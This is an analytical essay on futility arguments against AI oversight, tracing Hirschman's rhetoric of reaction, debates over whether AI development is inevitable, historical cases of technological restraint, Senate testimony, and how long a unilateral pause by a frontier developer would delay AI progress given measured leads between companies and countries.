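# Futility arguments against AI oversight and when they are warranted

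## What it means to call oversight futile

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which people outside or above a developer check, limit or direct AI. Examples include laws, safety tests, audits, treaties and human review of an AI system's decisions. A futility argument against oversight is the claim that such a measure will leave the outcome it targets essentially unchanged. People who make this argument usually conclude that the measure is not worth attempting.

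People with opposite hopes for AI argue this way. Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it, and some say limits could not hold it back anyway. Doom-leaning writers think advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and some say the currently proposed rules will not prevent it.

The futility argument is much older than AI. The economist Albert Hirschman described it in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of how people have argued against political reform since the French Revolution.

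### Hirschman's three arguments

Hirschman began from a 1949 lecture by the English sociologist T. H. Marshall, who described citizenship as growing in stages, with civil rights in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth, and the welfare state in the twentieth. Each stage met fierce opposition, and Hirschman looked for the arguments that recurred every time. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture he gave while still working on the book, explains why these arguments tend to be indirect. Opponents of reform usually face a public that approves of the reform's aim, so they endorse the aim, sincerely or not, and attack the means.

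Hirschman found three ways of doing this. A perversity argument is the claim that a measure will worsen the outcome it targets. The legal scholar Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, gives the example of seat-belt laws that supposedly increase deaths because belted drivers take more risks. A jeopardy argument is the claim that a measure will damage an earlier achievement, as when nineteenth-century critics warned that democracy would endanger personal liberty. A futility argument, the simplest of the three, is the claim that a reform will not "make a dent". Hirschman called the idea behind it a "law of no-motion" and traced its classic wording to the French journalist Alphonse Karr, who coined the maxim that the more things change, the more they stay the same.

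One of Hirschman's own cases is the vote in Italy. Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, two Italian social theorists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, held that every society divides into a minority that rules and a majority that obeys, whatever its formal constitution. If that is a law of social life, extending the vote cannot give ordinary people a real share of power. *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (Dunn, 1991) describes this as a sly form of attack because it takes so little to accept. A listener needs only a general weariness about politics, whereas accepting a perversity argument means believing the striking claim that a reform will backfire.

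Hirschman thought it was hard to call a reform both futile and perverse, and observed that the two arguments generally come from different critics. Someone who calls a reform futile assumes that society is too stable for it to change anything, while someone who calls it perverse assumes that society is so volatile that the reform will have the opposite of its intended effect. A reviewer in the magazine Chronicles was "not entirely" convinced, and the reviewer's own account of the Italian case shows how easily one argument can turn into the other. In that account, Mosca and Pareto argue that universal suffrage would strengthen the old upper classes' grip, which would be a perverse effect rather than no effect.

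A policy can be both futile and harmful if the two claims concern different parts of its effect. Sunstein discusses the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that policies aimed at individual behaviour achieve little directly and also draw support away from reforms of the wider system. This position is coherent, but it is a perversity argument overall, because a direct effect near zero plus a harmful side effect gives a harmful total. The claims can also coexist if they concern different goals. A critic may say that a national testing law will not slow AI worldwide, and also that the country will lose its lead. Both could be true if foreign developers make up for the lost domestic progress. The law then has a considerable effect and is futile only as a way to slow AI worldwide.

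### Verdicts given too early, and history on one's side

Mosca and Pareto began writing about the vote before most Italians had it. They based their forecast on a supposed law, with little experience of mass voting to test it against. Hirschman objected to this haste and, in a line that Sunstein quotes, wished that such critics would show "some openness to the unexpected, the possible". Legislators amend laws, officials learn to apply them and opponents learn to live with them, so an early verdict of futility applies only to the first version of a measure. That verdict may still be right, but on the day a law passes, its critics can defend only their reason for expecting no effect, since the results have yet to appear. Hirschman also raised the possibility that the long campaign of contempt for parliaments helped to destroy democracy in Italy and Germany between the wars, which would make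 the prediction of futility self-fulfilling.

Late in the work, Hirschman turned the same suspicion on his own side, arguing that progressives have a counterpart to the futility argument. He called it having history on one's side, the belief that events are moving towards a known destination and that resistance is pointless. The blog post *Reactionary and Progressive Laws in the Economic and Social Sciences* reproduces the passage in which he draws the connection. Conservatives looked for laws of stability that no reform could alter, while Karl Marx claimed to have found the "law of motion" of modern society. Hirschman treated any theory that all societies must pass through the same fixed series of stages as closely related to the futility argument. Both imply that deliberate effort makes no difference, either because nothing can start society moving or because nothing can stop it.

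Santiago Gerchunoff, who wrote the prologue to *La retórica reaccionaria* (Hirschman, 2021), a Spanish translation of the book, thinks this discovery changed what the book was about. After finishing the manuscript, Hirschman asked the publisher to replace "reaction" in the title with "intransigence", but the publisher refused. Gerchunoff sees the fault common to both camps as a stubborn confidence that a theory can predict the course of events.

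Fitting Hirschman's description of a futility argument counts less against a particular argument than admirers of his book sometimes suppose. A critic in the free-market Mises Review complained that it was unclear why sorting conservative arguments into types should tell against the people who make them, and the complaint is logically fair. Hirschman himself claimed only to establish "some presumption" that reasoning of this kind is often faulty, because people apply it so routinely to such different situations. Dunn adds that all three arguments can carry very urgent warnings. Research on "nudges" (reminders, warnings, default settings and other policies that steer people without forcing them) supports this. Sunstein, who favours nudges, reports that some have massive effects, some have modest effects, some have no measurable effect and a few backfire. A futility argument about a nudge is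 therefore sometimes correct, but we can't tell when from its form.

### The parts of a futility argument

A complete futility argument has four parts: a measure, a goal, a comparison of what would happen with and without the measure, and a reason why the two outcomes would be the same. Without the reason, it is only a prediction. In the Italian case, the measure is universal suffrage, the goal is a popular share in power, the comparison is with a narrow electorate, and the reason is the law that a minority always rules.

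People give different reasons for calling AI oversight futile. Some say that the technology will arrive whatever anyone decides, or that rival developers will supply whatever one developer gives up. Others say that nobody can enforce the rules, that people cannot understand the systems well enough to supervise them, or that half-measures are worthless. These are separate claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

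In everyday argument, "it won't work" can also mean several things that are not futility. A little notation keeps them apart. Let D be the difference that a measure makes to the probability of reaching its goal, V the value of reaching it, C the cost of the measure once it is in force, and q the chance that a government adopts it. If someone spends k on campaigning for the measure, the expected return on the campaign is

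q × (D × V − C) − k.

- "It will have no effect" is the claim that D is zero. This alone is a futility argument in the strict sense.
- "The effect is too small" is the claim that D is above zero but below what the speaker wants.
- "It costs too much" is the claim that D × V is less than C.
- "It will never pass" is the claim that q is close to zero, and it leaves D untouched.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule cuts the chance of a $5 billion cyberattack from 10 percent to 9 percent. That reduction is worth $50 million in expected losses avoided. The rule is therefore worth adopting if compliance costs $20 million but not if it costs $80 million, although the reduction in risk is the same in both cases. Even if the $20 million version has only a one in ten chance of passing, it is worth spending up to $3 million to campaign for it. It would be wrong to call the rule futile in any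 of these cases, though it might be a bad buy.

People often confuse the first two complaints. Sunstein mentions the objection that one nation's cuts in greenhouse gases "will do no good". Taken literally, this is false unless other countries emit more in response, because the cuts reduce total emissions. The objector usually means that the cuts are too small to solve the problem. Some critics of automatic enrolment in pension plans make a similar mistake when they say that it does far too little and that compulsory saving would do more. They are comparing automatic enrolment with a better measure, but a futility argument has to compare it with having no automatic enrolment.

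The formula also explains Dunn's observation that telling people an attractive action will have no important consequences is a much weaker reason against it than telling them the consequences will be nasty. When D is zero, only the drawbacks of the measure and of the campaign count against it. If these are trivial, a futile measure is harmless. So anyone who moves from "this will not work" to "we should not do it" needs another premise about drawbacks, such as money spent, lost time, or false reassurance that keeps people from trying something better.

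### The same measure with two goals

Whether a measure is futile depends on the goal as much as on the measure, as automatic enrolment in pension plans also shows. Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, whose work Sunstein discusses, argue that it can bring more people into a plan and still reduce total savings, because many of them settle for a low default contribution of 3 percent when they would have chosen a higher one. The policy would then succeed if the goal was to raise participation, but backfire if it was to raise total savings.

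Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March that is very good at finding flaws in software. A new law requires outside testing first, and the release slips to 1 May. If the goal was to prevent the release, the law is futile, because the model is on the market by the summer, as it would have been without the law. But the same two-month delay may be decisive if the goal was to give hospitals time to patch their software before criminals can use the model to attack it. Hospitals that need six weeks for the repairs are exposed without the law and protected with it.

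The law achieves the second goal only if someone tells the hospitals which flaws to repair and the hospitals use the time to repair them. If the repairs take six months, two months will help only the hospitals that can fix the worst flaws first. If another company releases an equally capable model on 15 March, criminals will have what they need by then and most of the benefit will be lost. A critic who raised any of these points would be making a proper futility argument about the second goal, with a reason that others could check. The objection that the model will eventually be released anyway applies only to the first goal.

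Advocates of oversight cause some of this confusion. A politician who promises that a testing law will "stop dangerous AI" sets a goal that a two-month delay cannot achieve, which invites the reply that the law is pointless.

### Who calls AI oversight futile

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three competing stories about AI risk, using one manifesto-like text for each. The doom-leaning text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of extinction from misaligned superintelligence. The accelerationist text is the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The third text, the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), represents industry critics concerned with existing harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers.

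Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three stories present the future as more or less settled unless people adopt the remedy each story offers. They say that some of the industry's scholarly critics also consider governing AI hopeless, because they see its harms as so deeply rooted in society. But they also write that this school of critics favours regulation and influenced the European Union's AI Act, so its members can hardly all think governance is hopeless.

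Three texts are a narrow base, and Oldenburg and Papyshev's description of MIRI as "fatalistic" needs care. Fatalism means treating an outcome as fixed whatever one does, without evidence that one's actions have no effect on it. In its text, MIRI warns that disaster is close to certain without an internationally agreed "off switch" for AI development. That forecast is conditional, and anyone who makes it must believe that at least one form of oversight would work. When people who lean toward expecting disaster call oversight futile, they are typically talking about measures weaker than a halt, such as audits and testing rules.

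Andreessen's manifesto is also not a pure futility argument. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Andreessen treats regulators as an impediment to progress, which implies that they have an effect. His main complaint is that oversight would work and would harm growth and human welfare. Accelerationists do call oversight futile when they add that the technology is coming regardless, as the AI company Mechanize does in an essay on the inevitability of automation. In Hirschman's terms, they are claiming to have history on their side.

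## The claim that AI will be built whatever anyone decides

The belief that AI will be built whatever anyone decides is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that people's choices hardly affect it. It is the most general reason for calling oversight futile because, if it is true, no law, treaty or boycott can prevent AI from being built.

### From Vinge to Mechanize

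The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected people to create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years, after which human affairs would be impossible to predict. He wrote that if this "can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large competitive advantages, including economic, military and even artistic ones, that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

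That reason does not quite support the claim, because a ban helps "someone else" only if someone else is free to go ahead, and this is least clear when every government is frightened. Vinge was also less fatalistic than his best-known sentence suggests. He accepted that superhuman machines might prove impossible, for example if the brain does far more computing than most researchers thought. He also believed people could still set the "initial conditions", much as a small push decides how an avalanche starts.

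In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) put the idea more carefully. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasoned that a neglected capability gets easier to reach as general knowledge and tools improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. He noted that the conjecture could be false if some technology is too difficult for any amount of effort, or if people never develop something they could have developed, even though research continues elsewhere. Anyone who wants a permanent ban is hoping for the second possibility, and Bostrom did not prove it impossible.

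The conjecture also leaves open the order in which technologies arrive, the laws that govern them and whether people use them. Bostrom himself coined the term "differential technological development" for influencing that order by holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a paper Bostrom published in 2002. So someone can accept the conjecture and still think that a good deal depends on policy.

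Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further. They belong to Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they believe that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but cannot stop it reaching the bottom. Their particular concern is AI agents that take over entire jobs, which they expect to win out over tools that merely assist workers. The argument has four premises:

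1. Different people often make the same invention independently at about the same time.
2. Isolated societies converge on the same basic technologies.
3. People can hold back a technology only if a substitute works about as well and costs little more.
4. AI that fully replaces human labour has no such substitute, and a country that refused AI would fall far behind.

### Inventions that several people made at once

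The examples of simultaneous invention are good. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining.

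These cases show that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had fallen ill in 1876, Gray would probably have introduced the telephone. But they do not show that laws and funding have no effect, because rival inventors often work under the same laws. Bell and Gray both sent lawyers to the patent office, so they were competing for a reward created by law. Measuring a law's effect requires comparing places or periods with different laws. A list of shared discoveries also omits inventions that several people could have made but nobody did.

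Some useful inventions came very late. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, writes that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. If the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas is right in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries, though they were profitable, because of a widespread and mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

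For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later, in 2022. In *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to the essay, Luke Drago replies that a series of choices made this possible. Google published the design behind today's language models when secrecy would have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return pledged the money for OpenAI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer, but he gives little evidence for such a large figure.

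Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism as an academic before joining Google DeepMind, suggests a limit to such effects in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Some of the main ideas behind neural networks are old but needed cheap computing. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so somebody would probably have found those ideas before long. This argument is persuasive for ideas that a student can test, but less so for the largest models, which require money and chips that few organisations have. A decision by a handful of investors or officials can therefore matter more for those models. Funding has also shaped AI's past. Maas notes that in the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

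### The Aztecs and the wheel

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet it had irrigated farming, cities laid out on a grid, the number zero, money, a monarch, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer from this that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago thinks people could have pushed handcarts. He adds that the Incas domesticated llamas but loaded goods onto their backs. Whether these societies preferred other methods or failed to adopt a better one, their history counts against the claim that everyone develops the same technologies in the same order.

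The example is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that useful technologies arrive eventually, since Mexico City now has cars. Drago objects that adding "eventually" makes the claim unfalsifiable. A better answer is that the Spanish brought wheeled transport to Mexico through conquest, so its arrival is not a case of two societies independently finding the same solution.

The choice of examples is also a problem. In *No True Scotland*, a later essay, Maas warns that it is circular to say that all civilisations converge on certain technologies if historians only count societies with those technologies as civilisations. He wants historians to include a much wider range of societies, though he accepts that we can probably learn more from recent ones that resemble our own. He also quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that market competition makes technical change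 more predictable than it was in ancient China or Rome. If Heilbroner was right, we can't learn much from the missing carts or the street grids about AI companies, whose researchers read each other's papers and whose managers seek money from the same investors.

### Nuclear power and human cloning

The essay's authors raise the two hardest cases themselves. The United States nearly ended nuclear power, and no country has developed human cloning.

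Barnett and colleagues argue that a country can give up nuclear power because it can still burn coal, oil or gas, or dam its rivers. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which no other weapon comes close to in power, and which many countries therefore built despite international efforts to stop them. The explanation is reasonable. Even without it, the American retreat from nuclear power would be weak evidence against their view, because other countries kept running reactors.

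Yet people sometimes create substitutes on purpose. Drago points out that renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it through its unprofitable years. A technology that has no substitute today may therefore have one later. In the 80,000 Hours interview, however, Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how much early investment could have changed the path of energy technology, because some options were much more practical than others.

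Human cloning is a harder case for the argument, and Barnett and colleagues admit that it "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This answer has some merit, because a cloned child needs some twenty years to grow up, while a company can sell an AI model as soon as it is ready. So the world's restraint over cloning is weak evidence that governments could refuse a technology that pays immediately.

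But this answer changes the premise, because a slow payoff can now explain restraint where substitutes cannot. Drago objects that this freedom lets the thesis survive any evidence, since its defenders can always say that a technology people refused was not decisive enough. The objection would fail if the essay had stated beforehand how large and how quick an advantage must be to defeat restraint, but it did not. A delay of one generation may also be too short to show that humanity can refuse cloning for ever, but anyone who wants more time to make AI safe would regard a delay of that length as an enormous success.

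The premise that AI has no substitute may be true of AI in general, but narrower or more closely supervised AI systems are obvious candidates to substitute for agents that replace people entirely. *Close the Gates* (2023), a proposal not to build superhuman general-purpose AI, argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from less powerful systems. Barnett and colleagues reply that a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. It is hard to dispute that businesses will want to buy systems that can work without people. But a country that bans or delays a particular kind of agent still has the rest of AI, so it would not face the same losses as a country that refused AI altogether.

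### Technologies that people gave up

Cloning is one of several examples of restraint. Grace lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed considerably out of concern for safety or ethics, including gene drives, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. Hardly any country pursues human genetic modification, even though no explicit international agreement prevents it, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace also lists vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, which may well have been a terrible decision but did slow their development.

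Maas wrote in a comment that his much longer list contains about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and that many still need further analysis. His Verfassungsblog essay mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", weather weapons, a planned Soviet computer network and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that armies used and forget those that were only planned.

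The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Some of the projects failed because they cost too much or because officials were fighting each other, so they are little evidence of whether deliberate restraint works. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but the limits of early batteries are an obvious alternative explanation. Many of the military examples also fit the Mechanize argument quite well, since a government that rejects death dust but keeps its nuclear bombs gives up very little. And nobody knows how many promising technologies went ahead in the same period, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

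Past cases of restraint refute the claim that people build everything that looks useful. Maas does not claim more than that for AI. He observes that restraint was easier when a technology needed long development before it yielded profitable products, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI, which companies can sell at every stage of its development.

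### When competition removes the choice

Dafoe offers the best account of why some technologies are hard to refuse. Critics of determinism say that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival gains an advantage by adopting it, the others must follow or lose resources, and perhaps their independence, to that rival.

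Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his telling, Japan's military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had largely forgotten how. This lasted roughly 200 years. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and powerful cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. This led to about fifteen years of upheaval, after which a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan had been able to choose to give up guns, but only for as long as stronger countries left it alone. Dafoe's interviewer pointed out that the sea also helped, because a state on the open plains of Asia would have had to worry about invasion much sooner.

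One case cannot establish a general rule, but broader research supports part of the mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology faster when international competition is stronger, because leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to pass policies that speed adoption. In their account, government decisions help technology spread, which counts against the idea that those decisions do not matter.

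Dafoe's account is more useful than a general claim of inevitability because it indicates when refusal should be possible. A country can refuse a technology for longer if the technology brings only a small or slow advantage, if no rival threatens the country, or if its rivals accept the same limits. AI looks difficult to refuse on the first two counts. The third depends on how well governments coordinate, which has changed before and can change again, though Barnett and colleagues treat it as almost fixed. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the pressure it exerts can change.

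### What "eventually" leaves open

Near the end of their historical argument, Barnett and colleagues concede that when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", although giving it up entirely is not. Most proposals for AI oversight involve only delay or regulation. Even if every premise of the essay were true, it would show that permanent bans fail but give almost no reason to reject safety tests, audits and licensing.

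In the essay's last section, Barnett and colleagues argue that people should speed up automation, partly because new medical cures could extend billions of lives. This argument also depends on timing. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI can do every job by 2040 without new laws and by 2045 with them. Barnett and colleagues would count the people who die in those five years of diseases that AI could have cured. A supporter of the laws would count the five extra years for testing AI systems and helping workers who are about to lose their jobs. They disagree about whether the delay is worth having, but both assume that the laws would cause it, so calling automation inevitable does not settle their dispute.

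Who builds the AI also matters. A careful company and a reckless one might reach the same capability a year apart and release it with very different safeguards. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often make a related mistake, treating any delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. She calls this a bad mental habit, since real forces and real delays have finite sizes.

Steering technology is still difficult. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says that anyone who wants to favour one line of development over another must find two practical ones and then predict the consequences of each. Investors would pay handsomely to be able to do even the first part. Yet he does not think the effort is pointless, and notes that the whole field of AI safety depends on the hope of developing protective methods earlier than the market would. He compares this to inventing seat belts before cars,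 which people could in principle have done.

The Mechanize essay is followed by an advertisement for software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks recruitment is the argument's real purpose. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of talented people, and recruits may feel better about the work if they think it will happen without them. He calls the outlook technocalvinism, after the theologian John Calvin, who taught that God had already decided who would be saved but still preached constantly to convert people. The commercial interest is a good reason to check the essay's claims carefully, but it does not make them false. It is also consistent to recruit people for something inevitable if they can make it happen sooner, but an engineer who accepts that reasoning cannot also say that joining makes no difference.

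### Inevitability in the Senate

Lawmakers use the argument too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of testimony into themes. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach argues that technology industry representatives promoted these ideas and that senators then adopted them.

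The clearest industry statement that AI is inevitable comes from William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said that AI algorithms are public and that anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker said in another hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without rules.

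Dally and Blumenthal make different claims. Dally's explanation concerns software that people have already published, which is hard to recall. It does not show that systems companies have yet to build can't be limited. Blumenthal was predicting that a pause would not happen, and he could still think one would work if it did. Leach reads the remark as a sign that belief in inevitability had led Blumenthal to rule out legislation that would slow or meaningfully shape AI. But Blumenthal was also complaining that there were too few "law enforcers" to prevent crimes, which sounds more like a request for rules than a reason to give up on them.

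The study has other weaknesses. Leach did the coding alone and set out to find the hidden influence of industry on how people understand technology. Leach calls the themes frequent without counting how often they occur. Leach also uses Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as an example, while acknowledging that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable.

Leach is also inconsistent about the number of witnesses, giving 21 in the description of the method but counting industry representatives as "ten of sixteen" in the findings. The appendix lists 21 names. Eight of them have only a technology-industry label, three more combine that label with academia or ethics research, and two are former industry employees. Depending on the definition, the industry's share was between 38 and 62 percent, which hardly justifies Leach's statement that the participants "overwhelmingly represent" it.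 The witnesses also included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who had signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The quotations are good evidence that some influential people talk about AI as unstoppable, but they cannot show how common the belief is in Congress or whether it has changed anyone's vote.

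## The claim that if we hold back, others will not

Someone can reject the idea that AI is inevitable and still think it pointless to hold back alone. Everyone together could refuse to build a dangerous system, but one actor's refusal seems to achieve nothing if others are ready to take over the work. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his cases is a scientist who disapproves of chemical and biological weapons but considers a job developing them, because somebody else will do the work if he refuses.

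People make the same argument about AI at three scales. An engineer says that if she turns down a job at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time), the next applicant will get it. A company says that competitors will train any model it declines to train. A government says that foreign rivals will go ahead if its own companies slow down. All of them rely on three premises:

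1. Whatever one actor gives up, others will supply.
2. They will supply almost all of it, and almost as soon.
3. Only the total matters, whoever supplies it.

The third premise is a moral claim, and some people reject it. Glover mentions the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who thought a decent person should refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie prevails anyway. Someone who turns down a job for that reason is not predicting any effect on the world, so a futility argument does not apply to the decision. But most proposals for AI oversight aim at an effect, so the first two premises matter most for them.

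### The replacement rate

The replacement rate, r, is the share of what one actor gives up that others then supply. If the actor gives up an amount A, the net reduction is (1 − r) × A. Holding back is strictly futile only when r is 1.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer who would have done 100 units of work a year declines a job, and the company hires someone who does 90. Then r is 0.9 and the company loses 10 units a year. If the second engineer left another AI company to take the job, that company has a vacancy too, and the whole field may lose more than the first company does. "Someone else will do it" is usually true of a popular job, but the replacement may be less good or start later.

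The rate r can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If rivals respond to one company's restraint by doing even more than it gave up, r is above 1 and the restraint backfires. If they hold back too, r is negative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a case of the second kind. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a flattering account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff.

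Glover also discussed a different excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits leave the whole village without lunch. No bandit would be replaced if he held back, so r is zero, and it makes sense to hold each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. A company that builds only a small share of the world's AI is using the bandits' excuse if it argues that its share is too small to matter, and the weapons scientist's excuse if it argues that its competitors would do the work anyway. It needs evidence about r only for the second argument.

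### How long a lone pause delays the frontier

A frontier developer that pauses loses mostly time, so it helps to restate the replacement rate in months. Let L be the leader's lead over its nearest rival and T the length of a pause that the leader takes alone. The pause delays the frontier, meaning the most capable model anybody has, by the smaller of L and T.

If the leader pauses for T months while a rival L months behind keeps working, the frontier does not advance until the leader resumes or the rival catches up. If the leader resumes first, it carries on from where it stopped, and every later advance arrives T months late. If the rival catches up first, it moves ahead, and every later advance arrives L months late.

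If a developer with a three-month lead pauses for six months, the frontier is delayed by three months and the leader ends the pause three months behind its rival. Nobody replaces the work the leader gives up in the first three months, and the rival replaces all of it in the last three, so r averages 0.5 over the pause but jumps from 0 to 1 when the lead runs out. Extending the pause to a year would put the leader another six months behind without delaying the frontier any further.

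The same reasoning applies to a slowdown. A leader working at half speed loses one month of progress every two months, so six months at half speed would use up a three-month lead.

The formula holds only if the rival would keep moving at the same speed whatever the leader did. A rival that learns by copying the leader's models has less to copy during a pause, so the delay could be longer than L. The delay could be shorter if the leader's best researchers get bored and join the rival.

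### The leads that researchers have measured

Leads between American companies are very short. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks after that. The margins of error are much wider than these differences, so it is unclear who was ahead. If a company with such a short lead paused alone for six months, it would delay the frontier by about two weeks, or not at all.

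The American lead over China is longer, though estimates of it vary a lot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. A gap measured this way shrinks again when a better open-weight model is released.

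Moonshot had launched the model by late October, before it published the weights, so the gap between the two countries was about a week shorter than Raschka's figure. But laboratories may reach a score with private models long before the public sees it. If American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is larger than the public one.

Other estimates of the American lead range from eight months to almost nothing. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Two months later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that an earlier Moonshot model had "all but erased" the lead, citing its first-rate results on front-end coding tests. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)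 put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but converting that figure to months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising.

Much of the disagreement is about what to test, because a model can be very close to the frontier at building websites and still be a long way behind at attacking them. The British and American government institutes examined the same Moonshot model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on 20.

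Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service, differ in a similar way. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates four to seven months, because the best open-weight model of June 2026 matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer attacks. Its earlier estimate was six to ten months.

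These figures overlap, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind on 3 December, by Raschka's measure. Each figure also measures the time since the leader passed the rival's current level. The formula needs the time the rival will take to reach the leader's current level, and the two times are equal only if the rival and the leader are improving at the same speed. With that caution, the table shows what a six-month pause would achieve.

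| Who pauses for six months | Who carries on | Measured lead | Delay to the frontier | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | About 2 weeks (Epoch AI, early 2026) | 2 weeks | 0.92 |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | 3 months (Raschka, December 2026) | 3 months | 0.5 |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | 8 months (CAISI, May 2026) | 6 months | 0 |
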